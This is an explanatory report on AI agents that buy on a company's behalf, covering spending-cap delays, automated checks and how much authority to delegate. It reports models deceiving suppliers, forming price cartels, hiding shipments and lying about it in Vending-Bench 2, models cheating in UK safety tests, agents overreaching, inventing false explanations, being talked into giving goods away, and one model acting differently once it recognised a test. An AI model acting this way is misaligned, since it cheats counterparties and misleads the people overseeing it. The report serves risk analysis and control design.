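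### Late spending data in advertising and cloud computing

Many companies already let software spend their money quickly on online advertising. An advertiser sets a budget, and the platform's software bids for individual ad views. *Set budgets and control your pacing*, a documentation page for Google's ad-buying platform Display & Video 360, warns that bidding can happen faster than the budget system can account for the money. With a high bid or a broad target audience, an advertiser may win many views within the same second. Google says advertisers are responsible for the actual cost, even when it exceeds the budget. However, another Google page, *Overdelivery on your insertion order budget*, promises an automatic credit for spending above the monthly budget, with exceptions such as campaigns whose budgets count ad views instead of money.

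Google Ads, the company's more widely known service, intentionally lets campaigns exceed their average daily budget. A campaign with an average budget of $10 a day may spend $20 on a busy day, as long as it stays within $304 for the month. Advertisers can't opt out of this, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*. Spending can also pass $20 by accident, when the system detects too late that the campaign has reached that limit. Google has agreed to cover this excess. In an example from Google's *About spending limits*, a campaign runs up $23 of clicks in a day, and the advertiser pays $20 while Google covers the rest.

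A daily cap can fail to prevent waste even when spending stays within it. On Sunday 23 April 2023, a fault in Meta's ad system made some advertisers spend their whole day's budget in the first few hours. Prices rose because so many ads were competing at once. *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch*, published by MediaPost, cites data from the analytics firm Varos showing that about 36% of 3,000 advertisers paid at least twice the normal price per view. Other advertisers complained that Meta had spent more than double their daily cap, and AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* put the overspending at hundreds of thousands of dollars for some larger brands. Search Engine Land reported that Meta told advertisers the cause was a problem with an automated system. One advertiser told Gizmodo that refunds could take months.

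Cloud spending data can lag by hours. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budget data up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass a threshold before it sends any notice. Customers of the data company Snowflake can have their budgets refreshed every hour, but Snowflake's *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) notes that this uses extra computing time, which can add to the customer's bill.

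AI model providers have moved closer to enforcing spending limits in real time. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for spending caps on Gemini models and makes users responsible for what they spend in the meantime. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let traffic continue, from hard limits, which block further requests. Hard limits act after a short delay, so spending can slightly exceed them.

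How much a budget can overshoot depends on the spending rate multiplied by the delay. None of these tools controls purchases of monitors, but their delays show what would happen if a company relied on similar data to supervise the manager's agent:

| Source of the delay | Length | What the agent could spend meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini spending cap | About 10 minutes | $300,000 |
| Snowflake's budget, on hourly refresh | Up to 1 hour | $1.8 million |
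| AWS's budget tool | 8 to 12 hours | $14.4 million to $21.6 million |

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* recommends setting a cap slightly below the real limit to allow for late data. This is sensible when the possible overshoot is small compared with the budget. With a budget of $100,000 and a possible overshoot of $300,000, no cap is low enough to guarantee that spending stays within the budget. Google Cloud also lets requests already in progress finish and charges for them, so even a cap that took effect instantly could be followed by more charges.

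### Can software check as fast as it buys?

Software speeds up checking as well as buying. Google Cloud's caps for AI services now act within minutes, while ordinary billing data can take hours (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). The Market Access Rule also relies on software to check every order.

Cheaper checks also justify a lower threshold. If an automatic check costs one cent instead of $40 and catches mistakes equally well, the $4,000 threshold worked out earlier falls to $1. The company can then afford to check almost every purchase, which it couldn't with human reviewers. If the check also stops the agent after its first bad purchase, the company risks $5,000, a fifteenth of what it risked with the manager. An agent under good automatic controls could well be safer than a person under weekly review.

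To keep losses from growing, the delay before a review has to shrink by as much as the buying rate grows. The agent can buy 960 times as fast as the manager during working hours, so replacing a weekly review with a daily or even hourly one still leaves the company much worse off. The check also has to be able to stop the spending. Knight's software displayed the problem when the market opened, but Knight kept losing money for 45 minutes.

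An automatic check may not catch mistakes as well as a human reviewer. Software can easily compare a price with a limit or look for duplicate orders, but it has more trouble recognizing that a team of six doesn't need twenty monitors. A company could ask a second AI model to judge that, but the second model may share the first one's blind spots. If it accepts a misunderstanding once, it will probably accept it every time the agent repeats it.

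Evidence from other fields suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

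In these studies, every model answered fixed questions using the same information. A purchasing check can use information that the buying agent didn't have, such as the number of people on the team or the monitors already in the cupboard. Its errors are therefore probably more independent of the agent's than those of a second opinion on the same request. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better models or tying answers to sources, not from consensus.

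Nagaraj and Lee go further, arguing that detection can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. This follows partly from their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, so it isn't a finding about how well monitoring works. Companies can at least partly reverse many purchases, and a fast check afterward still saves money on those. The assumption is often close to true for gift cards and completed bank transfers, so the check has to happen before the money is sent.

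The most dependable check of that kind is a weekly spending cap, which requires no judgement about monitors. Software would add up the agent's spending before each payment and refuse any payment that took the week's total above $75,000. The agent could then make at most fifteen purchases at its full per-purchase limit that week, even if nobody had yet understood what was wrong.

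## What mistakes AI purchasing agents make

A weekly cap limits how much the manager's agent can waste, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing or pay too much. Most of the public evidence on such mistakes comes from experiments in which an AI model runs a small business and buys its own stock. These models mainly have to make money, whereas the manager's agent has to fulfil a request within a budget. But they do have to find suppliers, bargain with them and pay them, and some used real money.

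### Models that run shops

Andon Labs, a San Francisco firm that tests AI agents, ran most of these experiments. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, searches for wholesalers, orders by email and sets prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch. Honest ones still bargain hard, and any supplier may go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs.

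In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 its predecessor Opus 5 averaged, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Chance could explain that gap, because Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5.

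The money in this test is imaginary, and some models recognize this. Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the benchmark. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. Andon Labs thinks the resulting caution explains only part of the model's low score.

The firm's real shops avoid some of this problem. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic reported that a second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and new tools, went better. Anthropic then moved on to a marketplace, the last of the trials in *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). The models in the first two phases are now well out of date.

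In 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit (SFist, *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, 2026). The shop's early loss was about $13,000 (bzh.life, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting). That is less than two months of the shop's $7,500 monthly rent, so it doesn't show much about how well Luna buys. Things don't seem to have improved by September, when SFGATE visited and found the shop "losing money fast", in the words of the headline on Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

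Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent and run real online businesses. In December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were running losses of between $18 and $503, and they had made 12 sales in total. Most of the losses probably came from choosing a poor business or from the business being new, and people who start online shops often lose money too.

### Buying something nobody asked for

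In a recent case, the investor Matt Smith gave his agent a photo of a shopping list, and it had 72 unwanted eggs delivered to his house. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, quotes the screenshots Smith posted. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the basket and could find no note explaining why. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but the list had no such line.

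In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to look for cheap eggs, but it spent $31 on a dozen.

Neither purchase would have come near a sensible spending limit. Simple software could have caught the mistake with Smith's eggs by comparing the basket with the list before payment. That works when a person has written down exactly what to buy, but it wouldn't if the manager asked her agent to "get the new starters set up", because the agent would have to write the list itself.

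Shop experiments rarely test this kind of mistake, because a model told only to make money has no list to depart from. They do show models overlooking things that a person would probably notice. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and forgot to schedule anyone to work on the opening day. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by one of Andon Labs' founders, describes a subtler case from the firm's café in Stockholm. The team asked the GPT model running the café to justify its opening hours. The model looked at past sales, found none outside those hours and concluded that the hours were right, although the café had never opened at any other time. A purchasing agent could make the same error and decide that a team doesn't need headsets because the team has never bought any.

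### Paying too much

Bargaining separates good models from bad ones more clearly. Andon Labs found that the best performers on Vending-Bench 2 get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Fable 5.2 did neither very well. 新智元 reported that it placed only small orders, which don't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more for the same goods.

Overpaying is hard to catch with the controls described so far because each purchase looks normal. A 40% premium would raise the price of the manager's $900 printer to $1,260, which is still far below her limit and would pass the three-way match. A company that counts only wrong purchases could miss most of its losses. If the agent overpays by 10% on everything it buys with the $100,000 monthly budget, the company loses about $9,100 a month, compared with $2,000 if the agent spends 2% of that budget on useless items.

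General improvements in AI don't guarantee better bargaining. Petersson was surprised that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 until he read Anthropic's account of the model. By his description, Anthropic had removed training meant to develop business skills. That may well be the reason, although nobody has tested the effect of that change alone. If it is, a routine model update could make a company's purchasing agent pay more, and the company might not find out until someone compared prices.

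### Keeping to a budget

Little evidence exists on whether agents obey a budget when they could spend more. Vending-Bench 2 doesn't test this, because the model has no money beyond its own balance. Luna had an explicit spending limit of $100,000, and SFist's account of its early mistakes doesn't include overspending, but this is evidence from only one shop.

The closest thing to a pattern comes from radio stations that Andon Labs let models run as businesses. One station accepted an offer of $250 for an advertising slot, but it spent its income almost at once, partly on new songs. Petersson's chart of daily cash flow shows spending closely following income, with little sign of long-term investment. The stations didn't necessarily break any rule, but an agent with this habit might treat a monthly budget as an amount to use up. A generous limit would then be expensive even if the agent never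 exceeded it. People also do this, particularly when unspent budgets lapse at the end of the year.

### Inventing facts

The second mistake Smith's agent made may be worse for a company than the first. After buying the eggs, it gave a plausible but false explanation, and only someone who still had the list could tell it was false. Andon Labs says that models misremember prices all the time. An agent that recalls a quote of $360 as $306 could reject a fair offer or promise the finance director a saving that doesn't exist.

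Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on questions they can't answer correctly. The rates vary widely between models, and some are above 50%.

These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model knows 80% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest, wrong guesses make up 10% of the total. The test also covers general knowledge, while a purchasing agent can usually look up a price or a stock level. Artificial Analysis doesn't measure whether an agent looks up such information, or whether it would place an order based on a guess. The differences between models are still large enough to matter to a company whose agent often has to work with incomplete data.

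### Being steered by sellers

Sellers can try to influence an agent to choose their product and pay full price. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, put shopping agents in a mock online store and varied the products' position, price, ratings and labels. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the agents chose it. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour endorsed ones. Like people, they preferred lower prices and higher ratings, but how strongly they did so differed sharply between models. A seller could win a substantial share of the market by making small changes to a product's description to suit the agents' preferences.

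In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues presented in 2025, AI agents bought from other agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The manager's agent could wait until it had several quotes, but it might then favour the first one on the list. Both experiments used models from 2025, so the size of these effects may have changed a good deal since.

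None of this requires the seller to lie. A signed mandate, which records what the agent may buy, wouldn't reveal the influence, because the agent would have chosen a permitted product at a permitted price.

Some sellers mislead buyers, and older models could be too trusting. Futurism reported that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier in Vending-Bench 2 before it had an order specification. In the version of the test where several agents compete, a Claude model deliberately directed its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. A purchasing agent that takes advice from other agents could be misled in the same way.

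Evidence on direct persuasion comes mostly from agents that sell. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. At the Stockholm café, a Gemini model accepted a customer's request for a 99% discount. The café became much harder to manipulate after Andon Labs replaced that model with a GPT model. But the new model also refused to give anything to an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers, a deal Petersson thought might have been worthwhile. A purchasing agent this resistant to persuasion could similarly turn down a real discount.

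A model that gives goods away under pressure would probably also accept a bad price under pressure, but these cases don't prove it. Journalists who set out to empty a shop are more persistent than most salespeople, though a dishonest supplier has more to gain. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that pay, describes 12 ways in which an attack on one part of such a system can cause harm in another, for instance when manipulated text leads to an unauthorised payment. It marks the types with little direct evidence as more speculative. The list can help a company decide what to defend against, but it doesn't measure how often these attacks cause harm.

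### Cheating to finish a task

Several models in Vending-Bench 2 also deceived their suppliers without being asked to. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or if its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

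The models behaved quite differently from one another:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy |
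| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing about thirty times |

The honest model earned the most of these five, so a company doesn't have to choose between good prices and honest bargaining. The test's instructions may have encouraged misconduct by telling each model that only its final bank balance would count. Some models may also have behaved worse because no real person could be harmed. Petersson mentions an earlier Fable model that considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated.

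A spending limit can't detect this kind of cheating because it usually makes a purchase cheaper. The soda deal would look like good work in the company's accounts. The harm would come later, if the supplier found out and stopped offering credit or sued.

Whether an agent lies seems to depend a lot on the model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from the same developer and had the same task, but only Sol lied. Andon Labs' examples don't show how often an agent would lie in real purchasing, or how much money a typical lie would cost.

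Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined cheated in its cybersecurity tests. When asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A budget is also an explicit rule, so these results are some reason to enforce it in the payment system instead of only stating it in the agent's instructions. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to find cheating may miss cases.

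*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. The cases show that this behaviour occurs outside tests, but METR gathered them as it found them, so they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

### How agents compare with human buyers

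The threshold formula needs p, the chance that a purchase is bad, and none of these sources provides it. Vending-Bench 2 reports a bank balance, METR's page lists incidents, and the stories about egg deliveries omit how many went well. The figures for human buyers are little better, because GAO's card audits mostly counted missing paperwork.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 over the benchmark's year, which would put Gemini 4 Carbon at 26% of that figure. Andon Labs calculated the figure as $206 a day for 302 days and didn't observe anyone earning it. Most people would probably earn much less. IntuitionLabs gives a human score of $844 for the original Vending-Bench, but that was a different test, so the score doesn't show how well people would do on Vending-Bench 2.

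There is at least good evidence that people overpay too, since the officers in the Punjab experiment saved 8–9% once they had more autonomy. That is less than Fable 5.2's 40%, but the officers were buying common goods from real suppliers, while Fable was dealing with simulated suppliers that sometimes tried to exploit it.

The size of agents' mistakes is just as hard to compare. Losses in these experiments are modest mainly because the experimenters put little money at risk. Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that seven real vending machines had taken in a little over $14,000 in total. An agent that makes a $500 mistake with a $500 budget might make a much larger one with a corporate card, so companies should be careful about setting limits based on small trials.

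Petersson's team has some direct evidence that errors repeat. A Gemini model running one of the radio stations had agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. To test whether this was a fluke, the team copied the station's history into a simulation and gave four models the same request 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A purchasing agent that behaved like Grok 4.3 would make the same mistake almost every time the same situation arose. However, the test covered only one request, unrelated to purchasing, and 25 trials without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%. The method would still suit purchasing well, because a company could copy its own agent's history and replay an order that went wrong.

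Repeated errors also make an agent's record harder to interpret. Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the agent's purchases are bad. If errors were independent, about 300 purchases in a row without a bad one would be enough. With a correlation of ρ between errors, n purchases provide roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 300 purchases are worth about ten, and ten good purchases can't rule out an error rate of 25%. The agent could build up an impressive record in a morning simply because nothing unusual had happened yet. The manager's record took years and covers many different situations, so each of her purchases probably counts for more.

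No experiment has yet given human buyers and agents the same requests, budgets and suppliers, and then counted the bad purchases and what they cost. The company could run a small version itself. It already has records of the manager's past purchases, including the ones she returned or disputed. For a few months the agent could propose purchases without making them, and she could note which ones she would have refused and why. Until the company runs a test like this, her good record supports her own $5,000 limit but is only weak evidence for giving the agent the same limit.

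## Whether an agent should inherit its user's spending limit

The manager's company still has to give her agent a limit. Copying her $5,000 limit takes the least work, and some software does it automatically. The company could instead give the agent only part of her authority, set a limit based on the agent's task and track record, or let the agent prepare purchases for a person to complete.

### Four answers in use

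Ramp comes closest to giving an agent the same authority as its user. According to *Payments*, Ramp's guide to connecting agents, an agent needs no identity of its own and uses the cards, permissions and funds (budgets with their own spending rules) of the employee who connected it. Lombardo (2026), in *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here*, similarly promises that agents connected to Coupa's purchasing software will act within the user's existing permissions.

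Even Ramp, which lets an agent draw on the employee's whole fund, restricts how the agent can spend it. For each website purchase, Ramp creates a card number that works once, at one merchant, up to the requested amount, and expires within 12 hours. Agents can't use these cards at pharmacies, securities brokers or betting sites, and can't yet pay for subscriptions with them.

The business software company SAP limits an agent to a subset of its user's permissions. The software enforces this limit (SAP, 2026), so it doesn't depend on anyone following a policy. However, the subset can include all of the user's permissions, so the rule only guarantees that the agent never has more authority than the user. Bucci and Lu go further in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for a digital identity industry group, and recommend delegating only the minimum authority needed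 for the purpose.

Others would give the agent a limit of its own. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with Capgemini, proposes a separate authorisation record for each use of an agent, so the same agent could have different powers in purchasing and in customer support. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes a similar record called a delegation contract. The payments company Stripe already sells cards for agents, and according to its *Issuing for agents*, a business can set how much an agent's card may spend, where and how often.

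The most cautious answer is to let agents prepare purchases but not make them. SAP offers an assistant that fills in requisitions and guides employees to the right purchasing channel. Brex, a card company, gives AI assistants read-only access, so they can look up a remaining budget but can't change it. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis takes an intermediate view in his essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*. He accepts agents that carry out reversible work but would keep final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions with people.

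An agent that only prepares purchases can gain authority without anyone deciding to give it more. Holmström warns that interface defaults turn advice into action. If the manager sees a completed order with a confirm button and has forty more waiting, the agent is in effect choosing what the company buys.

### Whose permissions the software checks

Most large software makers support two arrangements, one for agents that act for a user and one for agents that act alone. The details come from Ramp's *Identity*, Workday's *Agent Security*, ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* and the documentation for Microsoft's identity system, Entra.

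| Product | Agent acting for a user | Agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | The user's permissions | Roles that an administrator gives the agent (early access) |
| Workday | The overlap of the user's permissions and the agent's enabled skills | The agent's own permissions |
| ServiceNow | The user's roles, which the company can narrow to those on the agent's list | The fixed roles of a predefined "AI user" |
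| Microsoft Entra | Permissions delegated by the user | The agent's own identity |

Workday can stop an agent from doing something the user could do by hand. It first checks whether the user belongs to a group that may use the agent's skill, then checks the user's own permissions. A manager outside that group could create a requisition herself but couldn't use the agent to create it.

The second arrangement exists partly because some work has no obvious user. If an agent reviews software renewals overnight for six departments, it isn't clear whose limit it would inherit. Ramp recommends a separate identity for shared or background work.

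Giving an agent its own identity can also let people spend more than their own limits allow. When a ServiceNow agent runs as an AI user, it has all of the AI user's roles, no matter who started it. An employee with a $500 limit who is allowed to start an agent with a $5,000 limit could therefore use it to make a $5,000 purchase. ServiceNow lets companies restrict who can start each agent, and for purchasing agents that restriction matters as much as the agent's own limit.

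### The case for copying her limit

Inheritance leaves one person clearly responsible. If the manager's agent orders twenty useless monitors, Ramp attributes the order to her, and her director knows whom to ask. Spinellis writes that managers remain accountable when they delegate execution.

But someone can be responsible for an agent without sharing a limit with it. Ramp gives every standalone agent an owner, the employee who is responsible for it. The World Economic Forum wants named people to grant the agent's authority, accept the risk and supervise it. The manager could be responsible for an agent with a $500 limit as well as for one with a $5,000 limit.

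An agent that inherits a manager's limit of $5,000 per purchase can spend in minutes what she could spend in a week, even though inheritance creates no new authority on paper. NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in the security of software identities, says more generally that permissions that are reasonable for a person can be excessive for an agent.

The argument that existing rules still apply is stronger. SAP's agents go through the same approval workflows as its human users, and Ramp's agents inherit the approval chain of the employee who issued the card. A company that has spent years refining its rules doesn't have to write and maintain a second set. If a manager changes jobs and loses her budget, her agent loses it too.

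One of Ramp's three ways for agents to pay, still in early access, is an exception. It uses a protocol called x402 and draws on a separate wallet, and Ramp warns that the controls on cards and funds don't necessarily apply to it. An employee who assumes her agent is subject to all her usual controls could be wrong without noticing.

### What her limit was based on

The manager's limit reflects what the company knows about her. US government purchase cards make this link explicit. According to GSA SmartPay's *Purchase Training*, the course for cardholders, employees must complete training before they qualify for a card. Each account has a single-purchase limit and a monthly limit, based on the holder's delegated authority and the office's budget. Holders who fail to protect their account details may face disciplinary action.

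An agent has no job to lose, and the World Economic Forum says agents also lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and concern for reputation. The company can still discipline the manager, which gives her a reason to supervise the agent closely. But the threat of discipline works best on the person making the decision, and the manager may not see the order until it has gone through.

Bucci and Lu add that human delegates can interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask for clarification or decline to act, and that automated systems don't replicate this judgement. The second claim is too strong for current agents, which often ask questions and sometimes refuse. But the company has years of evidence about how the manager handles unclear cases and very little about how her agent does.

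Another objection is that copying the manager's permissions gives the agent far more than her spending limit. WorkOS, which sells login and access software, points out that a user may be able to delete records, export data and send emails on the company's behalf, whether or not the agent's task requires any of it. The manager can probably also approve her team's requests and read confidential supplier quotes. An agent that orders monitors needs neither power, and a dishonest supplier who manipulated it could exploit both.

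Inheritance can also undermine segregation of duties. Suppose the director also has an agent, with the director's authority to approve purchases. The manager's agent requests twenty monitors, and the director's agent approves them a second later. The records show a requester and an approver, but no person has looked at the purchase. If both agents run on the same model, they may also share a misunderstanding.

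Giving one person incompatible duties has destroyed much larger organisations than the manager's. Spinellis recalls Barings, a 230-year-old bank that collapsed in 1995. One of its traders, Nick Leeson, effectively controlled both his trading and the back office that should have checked it.

The overlap between an agent's checks and its owner's is easy to miss. Ramp's *Identity* illustrates a three-step approval chain for a $2,400 advertising invoice, in which an agent codes and matches the invoice, an employee called Dana Meyer approves it, and the finance team makes the final review. Dana also owns the agent, so she is responsible for the first two steps and only the finance review is independent of her. One independent check is probably enough for a $2,400 invoice, but a company would be wrong to count all three steps as independent.

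### Can she pass her authority on?

Before deciding how much of the manager's authority to give the agent, the company can first ask whether she may hand over any of it herself. Under a fairly old rule in the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an agent in the legal sense, such as a broker, generally can't pass on a task that calls for the agent's own judgement unless the principal has consented, expressly or by implication. If the agent properly appoints a helper, called a subagent, the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

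Courts developed these rules for people and companies, so they apply to AI agents at most by analogy. The analogy suggests that an employee with a $5,000 limit doesn't automatically have the right to let software use it. The company has to agree, and it may do so without much thought. By default, ordinary employees can connect AI tools to their own Ramp accounts, but agents can pay with Ramp's single-use cards only after the business enrols.

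Government rules are stricter. Under *1.602-1 Authority* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's rulebook for purchasing, contracting officers may bind the government only within the authority delegated to them, and they must receive clear written instructions about its limits. FAR's *13.301 Governmentwide commercial purchase card* lets contracting officers and other designated individuals use the card.

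The designation is personal, and GSA SmartPay tells cardholders that nobody else may use their account, including their staff and supervisor. A supervisor may well have more authority than the cardholder but still can't use the card. Giving the number to an AI agent seems to break this rule, unless the agency regards the agent as a tool, like a browser that fills in saved card details. That comparison works if the cardholder has already chosen the item and the seller, but it is much less convincing if the agent chooses them.

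Companies' own software often treats delegation between people in a similar way. Sage Intacct's *Set up delegation for purchasing approvals* describes an accounting system in which an approver who goes on holiday can pass requests only to users who already have permission to approve purchases. Delegating the work therefore gives no one new authority. If the company applied the same rule to AI, the manager's agent would need its own authority before it could stand in for her.

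A delegation policy that names AI agents would settle most of this. The World Economic Forum and Holmström both offer templates for one. The Forum's template sorts an agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and assigns an approver to each action with serious consequences. It can also include spending caps and rate limits. Holmström's template records what would make the agent stop and ask a person, and how the company can withdraw the agent's authority. Holmström considers such a record necessary for both routine procurement work and irreversible financial actions, but not sufficient for the latter.

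The entry for the manager's agent could be short. The agent may order equipment and software from approved suppliers, up to $1,000 per purchase and $10,000 a month, from her budget. It may not approve requests, add suppliers or buy gift cards. The manager is responsible for its purchases, and the finance director can suspend it. The policy should also state whether the agent may use other agents, because each of them raises the same question of whether authority can be passed on.

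### Authority that only narrows

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, which may hand it on again. To keep authority from growing along the way, Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines each agent's scope as the overlap of the previous scope and the agent's own role:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the person or agent at step i. A scope S has four parts: the resources it covers (R), the permitted types of action (A), the permitted classes of data (D) and the pairs of actions that nobody may combine (X). The overlap of two scopes is

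S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Combining two scopes keeps only the permissions found in both, but every prohibition found in either. Segregation of duties fits naturally into this approach. If the company prohibits both requesting and approving the same purchase, no later agent in the chain can remove that rule.

Applied to purchases, the overlap of two spending limits is the smaller one:

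| Step | What the role allows | Authority after the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Equipment, software and travel, up to $5,000 | The same |
| Purchasing agent | Equipment, software and gift cards, up to $8,000 | Equipment and software, up to $5,000 |
| Agent that renews licences | Software, up to $1,000 | Software, up to $1,000 |

The purchasing agent can do only what both the manager's permissions and its own role allow. It can't buy gift cards because the manager couldn't, and it can't book travel because its role doesn't include it. The World Economic Forum recommends the same rule for agents that call other agents. ServiceNow can apply it to the workflow, the agent and the agent's tool in turn, narrowing permissions at each step, but they don't narrow at a step that runs as an AI user with fixed roles.

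Muruaga adds that budget ceilings may only fall along the chain and that what earlier agents have used counts against later ones. Muruaga proves that under these two rules, the damage an agent could do never grows from one step to the next. The ceilings in *Bounded Agents* cover things like irreversible effects and computing costs, but the same accounting works for money spent on purchases.

Muruaga also tested the system by inserting harmful commands directly, as if an attacker had taken over the model. In one set of tests, the system reduced the success rate of attempts to leak data from between 75% and 100% to zero. Checking each action against the declared task cut the success rate of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. The protection also lowered the agents' scores for useful work by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another, so an agent with narrow authority will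 sometimes fail to finish a legitimate job.

These tests covered security rather than purchasing, and narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't prevent poor choices within them. An agent allowed to spend up to $5,000 on equipment can still buy ten monitors that nobody needs.

### Five agents and one budget

The narrowing rule compares each agent only with whoever gave it authority, so on its own it doesn't limit what several agents can spend together. Suppose the manager connects five agents, and each inherits her budget of $100,000 a month. None of them has more authority than she has, yet together they can spend $500,000 a month. In general, n agents with separate copies of a budget B can spend n × B.

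The company can prevent this by dividing the budget or by making the agents share it:

| Arrangement | Most that five agents can spend in a month | Most that one faulty agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a copy of the budget | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Each has a fifth of the budget | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| All draw on one pool | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One pool, with a cap of $40,000 per agent | $100,000 | $40,000 |

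Dividing the limit into equal shares is safe but awkward, because the agent that buys laptops may run out while the one that books travel still has $15,000. A shared pool avoids that problem, but one faulty agent can empty it and leave nothing for the other four or the manager. A pool with a cap for each agent seems the best of these arrangements, since the caps can add up to more than the pool without increasing the company's maximum loss.

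An advantage of inheritance is that connecting five agents to the manager's Ramp fund doesn't multiply her budget, because they all draw on the same money as she does. If the company instead issues five cards with separate limits, as Stripe's controls allow, someone has to make sure the total stays within the budget. But a shared fund requires software that keeps two agents from spending the same dollar at once.

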